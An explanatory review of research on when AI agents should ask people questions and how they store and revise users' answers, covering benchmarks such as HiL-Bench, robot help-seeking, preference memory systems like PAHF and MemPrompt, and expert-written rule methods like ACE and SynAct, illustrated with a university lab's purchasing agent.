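The simulated human makes the agent's work easier by answering at once, however many questions it gets, and by always giving the complete answer to a well-aimed one. The people who played the operator for Tang and colleagues, by contrast, often left out the fact the agent needed. But the simulated human makes the work harder by answering a vague question with only "irrelevant question", when a person would often say something useful or ask what the agent meant. The model behind it also rejects some good questions. It recognised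 91% of those that humans had labelled relevant.

### Different instructions and newer models

An agent's habits also depend on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it step by step. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of tasks in commercial coding agents. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both agents have a tool for asking the user questions but rarely used it. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

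The researchers then added a tool like ask_human and wrote instructions on when and how to ask. The instructions that worked best for Codex told it that it must ask or it would fail the task, and did not allow it to infer answers from existing code. With these instructions, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53% of the tasks. Claude Code solved only 12% with the same instructions and 15% with the version that worked best for it. Removing its permission to infer answers affected Claude Code more than firmly telling it to ask.

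So GPT-5.5 could ask useful questions without further training, but it rarely did so by default. For the lab's purchasing agent, a developer should try several instructions with the actual model and harness, since wording that works in one product may do little in another. The increase for Codex also came from tasks that all contained gaps, so an agent told to ask, and forbidden to work out answers itself, might pester the lab manager about routine orders.

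Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5 led a later version of the paper's own leaderboard, solving 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%. In October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Scale Labs does not name the measure, but in June its figures matched the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, so the October figures probably use the same measure. If so, the best score more than doubled in about six months.

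Solving a HiL-Bench task almost always requires resolving every gap, so these models must now be finding most of them. The scores don't show how many questions the models ask to do so. A model could reach 80% by asking 50 questions per task or by asking four. Two hundred of the tasks have also been public since the benchmark's release, so later models may have learned from them, although Scale Labs says it lists only models whose developers are encountering the prompts for the first time.

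### Rewarding a model for good questions

Developers can also change the habit itself. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model with openly available weights, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. Ask-F1 would have been a difficult reward to learn from because it arrives only at the end and doesn't identify which questions were good. The researchers replaced it with three terms:

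- 0.3 points for each question that targets a gap
- −0.1 points for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent asked about.

If a task has four gaps and the agent asks six questions, three of which target different gaps, it earns 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.35. The agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 4/5 = −2.6, which is less than the 0 it would have earned by asking nothing.

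With these numbers, a question earns 0.3p + 0.25p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that it targets a new gap in a task with four gaps. This is positive when p is above about 0.15, so the reward favours asking even questions that will probably be irrelevant. A developer whose users are busier could raise the penalty for a wasted question to 0.5 points, and p would then have to exceed about 0.48.

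In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Before training, the model's Ask-F1 was 18% on database tasks and 4% on coding tasks. Training on the same kind of task raised these scores to 46% and 21%. Training on the other kind raised them to about 30% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks.

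The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% on database work and from 1% to 7% on coding, although training did not reward solving tasks. Each test had only 30 tasks, so the gains are about four database tasks and two coding tasks. The Ask-F1 results are somewhat more reliable because 30 tasks contain more than a hundred gaps. The trained model's Ask-F1 on coding, 21%, is still lower than that of every larger model in the table.

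Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting and acting on uncertainty it cannot resolve. The transfer between database and coding work is evidence against the idea that it only memorised which database terms need a definition. But both kinds of task use the same ask_human tool and the same language model to answer, and every task hides at least three gaps with exact answers. A model could therefore do better on both without better judgement, by learning that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers.

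Testing the trained model on tasks with nothing missing would distinguish between these explanations. The model would ask very little if it had learned to recognise gaps, but would keep asking if it had learned that this test always hides something. It would also help to test the model with a different person or tool to ask, and to repeat the training with other models. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* reports that the skill it trained did not carry over to a task left out of training, which is a reason for caution. The experiment with Qwen3 shows that this kind of reward can improve questions in similar work, but not whether a model trained on databases would help the lab's purchasing agent.

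### A robot that learns when help will work

A good question always gets the right answer in HiL-Bench, but a robot's operator may be busy or give bad directions. Earlier researchers mostly based the decision to ask on the robot alone. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chung and colleagues had robots ask when they expected to perform worse, Xie and colleagues when a robot was in a state it might not be able to reverse, and Igbinedion and Karaman when a navigating robot's policy was uncertain. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a robot to consider both whether it can manage by itself and whether the operator is likely to help.

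The robot explores unfamiliar ground, such as tunnels, while an operator watches a map. If it gets stuck, the operator can place a waypoint for it to drive to. The researchers treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions by an agent that can't see everything relevant. The robot can observe its speed, its progress, the obstacles around it and its recent interactions with the operator, but not how skilled the operator is or whether help would work. At each step it either continues or asks for help.

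The robot's software summarises the recent observations as z and estimates Q(z, a), the total future reward from taking action a now. Training moves this estimate towards

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × the highest Q at step n,

where r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards over the next n steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The robot chooses whichever action has the higher Q. Because the estimate includes later steps, asking can be worthwhile even if the benefit takes a while to appear.

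The robot earns 1 point for a step in which it explores new ground and loses 1 point otherwise. When it asks for help and the operator's help leads to progress, it earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground it gains. If the help achieves nothing, it loses 1 point. If the operator ignores the request, the robot loses 1 point if it was making progress anyway and gains 1 if it was stuck. A successful request carries no penalty, so the reward does not reflect what else the operator might have been doing.

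Letting an untrained robot practise on people would waste a lot of their time, so Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from existing records. They had records of 134 simulated missions and added further interventions from a model of how 27 people had steered the robot. Software trained only on records can overestimate the value of actions that people or robots rarely tried, because nothing in the data corrects the error. The training method therefore lowers the estimated value of such actions. The software also had to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help.

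In new simulated environments, the robot explored 232 square metres on average with expert operators and 217 with novices. Under a fixed rule of calling for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found nothing new for 10, it covered 199 and 190. With LinUCB, a simpler learning method based only on the immediate reward, it covered 224 and 206. In 40 cases the researchers replayed the same situation with and without help, and help added 7.7 square metres on average, so some of the progress came from the help itself.

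They then tested the policy with 20 people, most of them novices, who supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the labels on its photographs. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions:

| Result | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests for help | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
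| Workload reported by the operator | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than under the fixed rule and made 37% fewer requests. The operators also found the work easier, even compared with having no requests at all, because they no longer had to keep checking whether the robot was stuck. They did not rate the learned requests as noticeably more useful, and they trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions. The human study did not test LinUCB, which had come much closer to the learned policy in simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires looking several steps ahead.

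This is better evidence about asking real people than HiL-Bench provides, though it covers only one outdoor task and a small group. The robot learned only when to ask and kept nothing from the answers, so it would need help again in the next narrow passage. A purchasing agent with such a policy might learn that the lab manager judges suppliers well and shipping times poorly, without remembering anything she said about either.

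### Questions and interruptions in real use

In real use, people correct an agent as well as answer its questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also increased as tasks got harder, but more slowly.

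In a separate sample of cases where Claude Code stopped, it did so most often (35%) to offer the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Many of its questions therefore concerned preferences or permission, which HiL-Bench hardly tests.

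In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. The agent probably should have asked a question first in some of these cases. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were to change the requirements partway through, so changes of mind don't explain most interruptions.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each step and instead intervening when they see a problem. This approach can work well for programming,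 where users can undo most mistakes. In a broader sample of its customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible. This approach would work less well for the lab's payments.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used Claude to classify the sessions because privacy rules prevented people from reading them. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before coding, may affect how often it asks. The data end in early 2026, and the sessions are overwhelmingly about software. The data show that a deployed agent asks fairly often, and more often on harder work, but they don't show whether it asks about the right things.

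This is why Claude Code can ask more often than its users interrupt it and still solve only 3% of HiL-Bench tasks with default settings. The benchmark's researchers know about every gap because they put it there. In real use, someone has to notice that the agent guessed instead of asking, and a user who has stopped approving each action has fewer chances to do so. The laboratory could measure how often its own agent guesses without asking by mixing a few test orders with known gaps into the real ones. It could also add some complete orders to see whether the agent asks about those too.

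## Storing a user's answers and revising them

An agent meant to ask less over time has to save each reply so it can find it later, and update what it saved when the person changes her mind. The robot that Jiang and colleagues trained didn't have to do this. In February 2026 Liang and colleagues, whose agent brought Kate the wrong drink, published a system that does both, called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). The researchers, most of them at Meta or Princeton, kept its memory simple because they wanted to study feedback rather than storage.

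### From a reply to a note

PAHF keeps a separate list of short notes for each user. It stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that retrieval uses to find the closest notes. Suppose the purchasing agent uses PAHF and asks whether it may pay the antibody company $1,800 in advance. The lab manager replies, "Fine, they're reputable."

A language model first checks whether the reply contains any personalised information, and the system discards replies that don't, such as "Thank you". The manager's reply would probably be kept because of its second half. A reply of just "Fine" might be discarded, because the prompt includes the reply but not the question it answers.

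The model then condenses the reply to a note, for example "The lab manager allows prepayment to reputable suppliers." The system finds the most similar existing note and compares the similarity with a threshold, τ. Suppose τ is 0.80, and the closest note, "The lab manager prefers suppliers that invoice after delivery", has a similarity of 0.84. Because 0.84 is above the threshold, the model merges the two into "The lab manager prefers suppliers that invoice after delivery but allows prepayment to reputable ones", which replaces the old note. If the similarity had been below τ, the system would have added the new note and left the old one unchanged.

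If the similarity threshold is too low, the system merges notes about separate matters, and each rewrite may lose a detail. If it is too high, an outdated note can remain alongside its replacement, and a later search may return both. Similarity also doesn't show whether two notes agree. "Always prepay reputable suppliers" and "never prepay reputable suppliers" would probably score as very similar. That helps the system find the note it has to change, but the model still has to work out which one currently applies.

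PAHF therefore uses another prompt to check whether the feedback signals a change of preference. The prompt lists phrases to look for, such as "used to like" and "changed my mind". A preference that applies only in particular circumstances, such as liking something when tired, doesn't count as a change. By this test, "We don't prepay any more" would be a change, while "not for equipment" would be a condition to add to the existing note.

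Suppose that next month a new reagent supplier asks for a $400 deposit. PAHF searches the notes using the request and what the agent can see, and retrieves the few closest matches. The model summarises whatever is relevant to the task, and PAHF adds the summary to the agent's input before the agent chooses an action. The agent would probably find the merged note and pay if the company looked reputable. Because PAHF has only one kind of note, permission for one payment has become a standing preference.

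The merged note also omits the date, the amount and the manager's own words, so nobody can check it against what she said. In one of the researchers' examples, a user called Avery is asked for a favourite drink and answers, "Herbal tea, please." The agent later retrieves a note that herbal tea is Avery's favourite morning drink, although nothing in that exchange mentions the morning. That detail may have come from another of Avery's tasks, or the model may have added it. A laboratory could avoid this doubt by storing the original question and reply, with the date, next to each note.

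### Questions before, corrections after

PAHF has two feedback channels. If a request is ambiguous and the agent finds no relevant note, it asks before acting and stores the answer immediately. If the action is wrong, the user can correct the agent afterwards, and the correction goes through the same steps. Only a correction helps when the agent is confident but wrong, as in the example of Kate's drinks.

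Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mistakes of an agent that uses both channels. Over T tasks,

E[R_T] = O(K + γT·m^−k).

R_T is the agent's regret compared with an ideal agent that always knows the user's preferences. The ideal agent never errs, so R_T is the number of tasks the agent gets wrong, and E[R_T] is its expected value. K is the largest number of times the preferences can change. γ is the share of ambiguous tasks, where even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. On each ambiguous task the agent asks up to k questions, each with m possible answers. The O means that the formula omits constant factors, but these are all 1 in the proof, so the formula can be used as it stands.

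Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders, the manager's preferences change 5 times, 20% of orders are ambiguous, and each question offers four answers. With one question per ambiguous order, the limit is

5 + 0.2 × 1,000 / 4 = 55 mistakes.

It falls to 17.5 with two questions and to about 8 with three. More questions cannot bring it below 5, because the agent discovers each change only by making a mistake.

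Without corrections, the agent can do much worse. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the right one switches once, at a random moment. Tasks look the same before and after the switch, so the agent can't tell when it happened. Its best plan is to change actions halfway through, which still gets a quarter of the tasks wrong on average, or 250 out of 1,000. An agent that receives a correction after its first mistake makes no others.

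The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that the agent can always find a well-balanced question, meaning one that cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, whatever the answer. It also assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that one correction is enough to put the agent right until the next change. If the manager noticed and reported only a quarter of the mistakes, the agent would make four per change on average instead of one. A single change of circumstances may also alter several preferences. If a budget cut changes the manager's views on prepayment, delivery charges and pack sizes, the agent learns little about the others from a correction about one, so it would be safer to count the cut as three changes.

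Regret also leaves out the cost of asking. To bring the expected mistakes on ambiguous orders down to about 0.2, the agent would need to ask five questions about each of 200 orders, which at $15 per question would use $15,000 of the manager's time. The formula also treats γ as given. In practice, stored answers should make fewer orders ambiguous, which is the main reason to store them, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly this happens.

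### When the preferences changed

Liang and colleagues tested the system with simulated users in two settings. In household tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch something or put it away, and the agent chose among four actions. Each user had preferences in nine categories, with exceptions. One user, Alex, liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In shopping tasks, 20 users each wanted a product such as a television or a camera. The agent could choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if every listed feature was acceptable. Many of the wrong products had several features the user loved and one the user would not accept.

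The experiment had four phases. In the first, the agent began with an empty memory and learned from feedback. The second tested it on new requests without feedback. The third repeated the scenes and requests from the first, but the users' preferences had changed, so the drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink. The fourth tested the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback. The researchers compared four versions of the agent, all running on GPT-4o, and allowed at most one question per task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version got right.

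| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions beforehand only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections afterwards only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's running text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but in its table these are the results before it.)

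After the household preferences changed, the agent that could only ask beforehand got 35.7% of tasks right. An agent with no memory got 44.8%, and one that could both ask beforehand and receive corrections got 68.8%. By the third phase, the first agent had notes from earlier answers for most requests, so it no longer saw any ambiguity and rarely asked. The examples in its prompt show it asking about a favourite drink when it has no note on the subject, and fetching the drink when it has one. When Avery switched from herbal tea to coffee, the agent found the old note and brought tea. It could not receive corrections, so the note stayed the same and the agent brought tea again in the final test.

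The agent with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% after the reversal, even though it had learned nothing. The researchers had given the original users unusual preferences so that common sense would not help, and many of the reversed preferences were probably more ordinary. The reversal was also close to the worst case for old notes, because it turned most of them into bad advice. People's tastes usually change a few at a time, so an outdated store would normally do less damage.

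Shopping did not show the same fall. The agent that only asked beforehand scored 56.0% after the change, far above the 27.0% for the agent with no memory. The researchers had reshuffled the shopping preferences at random instead of reversing them, so some old notes would still have been true by chance. That may explain why the agent with notes did not score below the one with no memory, but it doesn't explain why all three agents with notes did so much better on the second shopping test than on the first. The two tests may not have been equally hard for an agent with notes, so the rise to 56.0% is weak evidence that an agent can cope with drift by only asking beforehand.

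The household result held up when the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the agent, used GPT-4.1 to play the users, or stored the notes in a different database. In these tests, the agent that only asked beforehand scored between 30.4% and 36.2% after the change, while the agent with no memory scored between 42.7% and 44.8%.

Questions added little to the final scores once the agent also received corrections. After the household change, the agent that could ask questions and receive corrections scored 68.8%, and the agent that received only corrections scored 68.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Questions helped more while the agents were still learning, because an agent that could ask avoided many early mistakes. Bringing the wrong drink only means a short walk back to the kitchen, but for the purchasing agent's bank transfers, avoiding early mistakes may be the whole benefit of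 asking.

### Corrections that never come

The simulated users were unusually helpful, correcting the agent's mistakes and often announcing that they had changed their minds. One version of Avery says, "I've completely flipped my preferences", and explains that herbal tea used to be the favourite. A real person might just say "Coffee, please", which could mean that coffee is their new favourite or only that they want it that morning. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

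A person can also correct only what she notices. *Proactive Service Agents* points out that a system that stays silent cannot observe whether the user needed help. The same lack of feedback can leave an outdated note uncorrected. Suppose the agent has a note that the manager never prepays new suppliers, but she has since become more willing to do so. The agent passes over a cheaper supplier that wants a deposit and buys from the usual one. The order arrives as expected, so the manager has no reason to correct the note. She would have complained quickly about an unwanted prepayment, so notes that allow too much are more likely to be corrected than notes that allow too little. The agent could reduce this imbalance by mentioning in its order summary which options it ruled out because of a note.

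An experiment in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) also suggests that agents benefit from looking beyond what they have recorded about a user. Agents learned each user's preferences from yes-or-no reactions, and halfway through the researchers replaced all the preferences at random. On a later test, an agent with a written profile of the user scored 29.4%, compared with 32.6% when preferences had stayed the same. A statistical method that kept trying alternatives adapted to the new preferences during the second half. A purchasing agent can't safely make prepayments just to see whether anyone objects, but it can occasionally ask whether an old note still holds.

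How much the agent learns also depends on what the feedback contains. Tablan and colleagues ran an agent four times on each of 97 simulated banking requests, with a memory that persisted between attempts. The agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without the memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Because the requests were repeated, these gains mostly show that the agent could fix its earlier mistakes, not that it could handle new requests.

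Their system also waits until the task is over before writing anything to memory, so a confident mistake made partway through cannot be saved as a lesson. If the only feedback is that the task failed, the system may record what to avoid but not what to do instead. PAHF saves answers before acting, which is reasonable for a user's own statement of her preference but would be riskier for the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous reply.

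### Storing individual cases

An agent can store each case with the correction it received, instead of merging replies into notes. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that often misunderstood requests. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might answer "wood", which only sounds similar. *MemPrompt* stored users' corrections outside the model instead of retraining it.

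Each answer came with the model's interpretation of the question. In this example, the model had interpreted the question as a request for a homophone, a word that sounds the same. The user could then explain that "similar to" meant "with similar meaning", even if she didn't know the right answer. The system stored the question with this correction. When someone later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system found the earlier question and, if the match was close enough, added the correction to the new one. A purchasing agent could similarly write, "I took 'the usual antibody' to mean the rabbit one", which the manager could quickly correct.

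The researchers compared MemPrompt with GPT-3 alone and with a version that added as many recent corrections to every input as would fit. On questions about word relationships, such as synonyms and homophones, GPT-3 alone interpreted 37% of the requests correctly, the version with recent corrections 80%, and MemPrompt 98%. On scrambled words, the two versions with corrections scored 91% and 90%, and GPT-3 alone scored 77%. Filling the input with recent corrections cost about three times as much as retrieving the relevant one.

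These tasks suited the method because each had only five kinds of request, so one correction could fix many later questions. Moral judgements were harder because descriptions of similar cases could share almost no words. For example, filling in a false timesheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party are both cases of lying to authority. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict what correction a new case would need, then searched for stored corrections similar to the prediction. Accuracy was 34.4% for GPT-3 without memory, 38.5% with ordinary retrieval and 45.2% with the second model.

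Some errors came from retrieving a case that resembled the new one in an irrelevant way. In one example, a person was pleased to find on Instagram that an ex-girlfriend had become less pretty. The system retrieved a correction about looking at someone's social media, which it judged to be good, when the issue was judging people by their looks.

A store of cases preserves details that PAHF's merged notes can lose. If the manager approved $1,800 for an antibody that no one else had in stock, the agent can look up those details and see how a $400 deposit for a common reagent differs. But when she changes her mind, the old cases remain. After ten approvals and one recent refusal, a search that ranks cases only by similarity may return mostly approvals. The search needs to consider dates too, or the agent has to mark the old cases as replaced. Madaan and colleagues used simulated feedback from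 one user at a time, and expected entries from several users to conflict.

### Full transcripts and graphs

The simplest approach is to keep everything the person and the agent wrote and search it when needed, which avoids losing details in a summary. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of memory systems, simulated users who commented on a model's work in 11 sets of tasks, including legal and academic ones, and tested whether the stored comments helped with new tasks of the same kind. None of three well-known, more elaborate systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, consistently did better than ordinary retrieval over the transcripts. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, a model without any memory did better than all of them.

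Ai and colleagues suggest that the systems' designers built them to remember facts. The systems did beat a simple word-matching search on a test that asks what someone said earlier in a long conversation. A comment such as "this summary buries the main finding" differs from a fact to recall because the agent has to work out what to do next time. MemoryOS was also slow, usually taking more than 17 seconds per case to store what it received. Most of these results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a stronger one might make better use of the same memories.

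A model with a large enough input can read the whole history instead of searching it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with notes the agent wrote itself and with retrieval. The tasks included ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 simulated users. These users revealed over 2,000 preferences through conversations, orders and browsing, and their preferences changed over time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, completed 14.0% of tasks when it read everything, 23.1% with its own notes and 20.5% with retrieval. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best when it read everything, completing 45.6% of tasks, compared with 42.7% with its own notes and 42.4% with retrieval. Condensing the history appears to help a model that handles long input poorly, but to remove a little detail that a stronger model could use.

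Notes also made DeepSeek-V4-Pro less consistent. It completed 26.7% of tasks on all four attempts when it read the full history, 24.7% with retrieval and 20.7% with its own notes. This may be because the model wrote down different things each time. A purchasing agent could keep short notes for routine use and reread the full history before a large payment.

A graph store records items such as people, companies and orders as nodes, and the relationships between them as edges. In *Graph-based Agent Memory*, a survey of such systems, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that simpler stores have weaknesses: a buffer of recent conversation loses older information, embedding search handles structured relationships poorly, and an event log is hard to update or to query in complex ways. Edges in a graph can also carry timestamps, so a change adds to the history without erasing it.

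The agent could store the manager's reply as an edge from her to the antibody company, labelled "approved prepayment of $1,800" with the date and her reason. If she later decides against prepaying that company, the agent adds an end date. It can then look up what she currently allows for this company and still explain why it paid in March. However, the software has to extract the right nodes and edges from "Fine, they're reputable". If it attaches the approval to all reputable suppliers, the error will persist in a graph just as it would in a note. Yang and colleagues report that graphs do better in applications that need consistency over many sessions, but this doesn't show that graphs are the best way to store people's answers.

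*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, describes other designs. Some systems weaken memories over time, and others store feedback with the context in which it is valid. Weakening memories over time works better for a user's taste in drinks than for a warning about a fraudulent supplier, which matters just as much after a year without use.

### From the store to the action

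An agent can store a user's answer and still not follow it. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a short standing profile of the user in the model's input. On a test of whether models follow preferences from earlier conversations, Leto included the relevant preference in the input in 84% of cases, compared with 12 to 69% for other memory systems. When the preference was in the input, the agent followed it 64% of the time with Leto, compared with 32 to 56% with the others. Overall, the agent using Leto had the preference in its input and followed it in only about 54% of cases.

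Preferences about how the agent should behave seem especially hard to apply. The manager might not want any questions about orders below $50, or might want to see every message before it goes to a supplier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested 14 such preferences, which could differ between work and personal life. Four simulated users, modelled on characters from television comedies, each worked with an agent for 99 sessions over four simulated months. They never stated their preferences, but reacted when the agent did something they liked or disliked. Five times per user, an event such as an action with a bad result changed one preference.

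Three retrieval-based memory systems, including Mem0, did no better than an agent with no memory at choosing the behaviour a user wanted. An agent that kept its memory in files did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, for example by treating a wish about work as one about family. The agents struggled partly because they had to infer preferences from reactions, which is harder than storing an answer to a direct question. But Li and colleagues found that the model's usual behaviour was hard to override even when the right preference was available.

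Their test environment used software to carry out whichever behaviour the agent chose, such as holding an action until the user approved it. The laboratory could similarly enforce a rule about first prepayments by having the payment tool hold each transfer until the manager approves it, even if the agent has not found its note.

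## Turning experts' corrections into rules

So far the purchasing agent has learned from one lab manager. Suppose the university now gives it to 40 laboratories, and the finance office corrects it a few hundred times a year. The agent could store each correction separately and search for the closest one, as it does with notes on one user's preferences. But the university may prefer a short rule drawn from many corrections, such as "Before paying a deposit, check that the bank account matches the supplier register."

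A rule like this can cover an order unlike any earlier one, for which a search for similar cases would find no match. It is short enough to include in every input, and a finance officer can check one sentence more easily than 300 transcripts. Using many corrections to write the rules also shows which mistakes recur. Thirty deposits with the same fault suggest that the agent lacks a check, while a single faulty deposit may be due to an unusual supplier.

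Condensing corrections into a rule loses exceptions, exact figures and reasons. If three of the thirty corrections concerned foreign suppliers, which the register doesn't list, a one-sentence rule will probably leave them out, and the agent will hold every foreign deposit. Repeated condensing can do more damage. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model rewrote all its notes at every step. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

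### Playbooks that agents write for themselves

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, avoids these rewrites by keeping the notes as a list of separate entries, which they call a playbook. A model attempts a task, reviews the attempt, and writes each lesson as a short entry. Ordinary software then adds the new entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry records how often it has helped or misled the agent. An exception for foreign suppliers could therefore stay in the playbook beside the general rule.

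ACE needs no expert if the agent can see how its attempts turn out. On AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, files and similar work, the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 42.4% to 59.5% as it wrote its playbook. It had no access to the right answers but could learn from whether its code worked. When the task was to label items in financial documents, it had no such signal, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the right answers available, it rose to 76.7%. (A second financial test, on calculations, improved either way.)

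Paying deposits is closer to the labelling task. A transfer to a fraudster goes through like any other, so an agent that builds its playbook only from its own experience could record the payment as a success. It needs corrections from someone who knows more than it does.

The best length for a playbook also varies. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that revises both the playbook and the procedure for building it. The resulting playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. A university that limited every rule to one sentence would probably lose useful detail in some areas of its work.

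### Finding the decisions worth an expert's time

A task may take an agent 17 steps, of which one or two determine the result, so an expert who reviewed whole transcripts would spend most of her time on the others. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), a method developed at Amazon, therefore selects individual decisions for the expert to review. It distinguishes slips, which an agent can fix by trying again, from gaps in the agent's knowledge, which it can't.

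The agent attempts each practice task eight times, with some randomness in its choices. Software looks for points where the agent was in the same state in several runs but took different actions. In the experiments, it treated two runs as in the same state if the agent had taken the same actions in the same order up to that point. It also records how each run ended, for example which database query the agent submitted, but doesn't need to check whether that query was right.

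Each decision then gets a score, the mutual information between the action A and the final outcome O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − Σ (n_a / N) × H(O | a), summed over actions a.

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for choosing questions. N is the number of runs, n_a is the number that took action a, and H(O | a) is the uncertainty about the outcome among those runs. The score is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

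Suppose the purchasing agent practises ordering an antibody in a test copy of the catalogue. In four runs it searches by name and orders product X. In the other four it searches by catalogue number and orders product Y. The two outcomes are equally common, so H(O) is 1 bit. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If two runs search by name and six by number, again with a different product for each, the score is

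−0.25 × log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 = 0.811 bits.

If every run orders the same product, whether it searched by name or by number, H(O) is 0 and so is the score. The agent's choices varied just as much, but an expert would learn nothing important from seeing them. Many decisions score somewhere in between. For example, if four runs search by name and lead equally often to X or Y, and four search by number and lead equally often to Y or Z, the score is 0.5 bits.

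The score can be high even when all eight runs fail, if they fail in different ways. A score based on success would be zero for these tasks, although the agent may need help with them most. In one experiment, 20 of the 49 decisions that went to the expert came from tasks where every run had failed.

But the method misses an error the agent makes every time. If all eight runs pay a fraudulent deposit, there is no second action to compare, and the expert never sees the decision. The method also ignores any action that appears only once. An action the agent takes a tenth of the time has only a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight runs. Chance also creates some false signals. When two actions make no difference to the outcome, the score still averages 0.12 bits with two possible outcomes and 0.35 bits with four. Liu and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank decisions.

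### Writing the rule and deciding when to show it

SynAct takes the highest-scoring decision from each practice task and sends the top few of these to the expert together. For each decision, the expert sees the goal, two actions, what followed each action and, where known, whether the run succeeded. The expert looks for recurring mistakes and writes a rule of two to four lines, along with a description of the error it prevents.

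One of the benchmarks is a text game about crafting items from recipes. The agent had tried to craft items without the materials, which led to endless retries. The expert's rule was to make sure it had all the materials before crafting anything, add up the quantities needed, stop repeating commands that failed, and make intermediate parts first. Because the rule named no particular item, the agent could use it for recipes that had not come up in practice.

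On a new task, the agent first works without the rule. If the benchmark's checker marks the attempt as a success, the agent stops. If not, the agent's own model compares the failed attempt with the description of the error. The agent gets the rule and one more attempt only if the two match.

This procedure, which Liu and colleagues call a gate, therefore needs a success check and a second attempt. The gate can't protect the laboratory from mistakes that can't be undone, such as paying a deposit to a fraudulent supplier. The laboratory has no second attempt because the first has already sent the money, and it has no success check because weeks may pass before anyone learns of the fraud.

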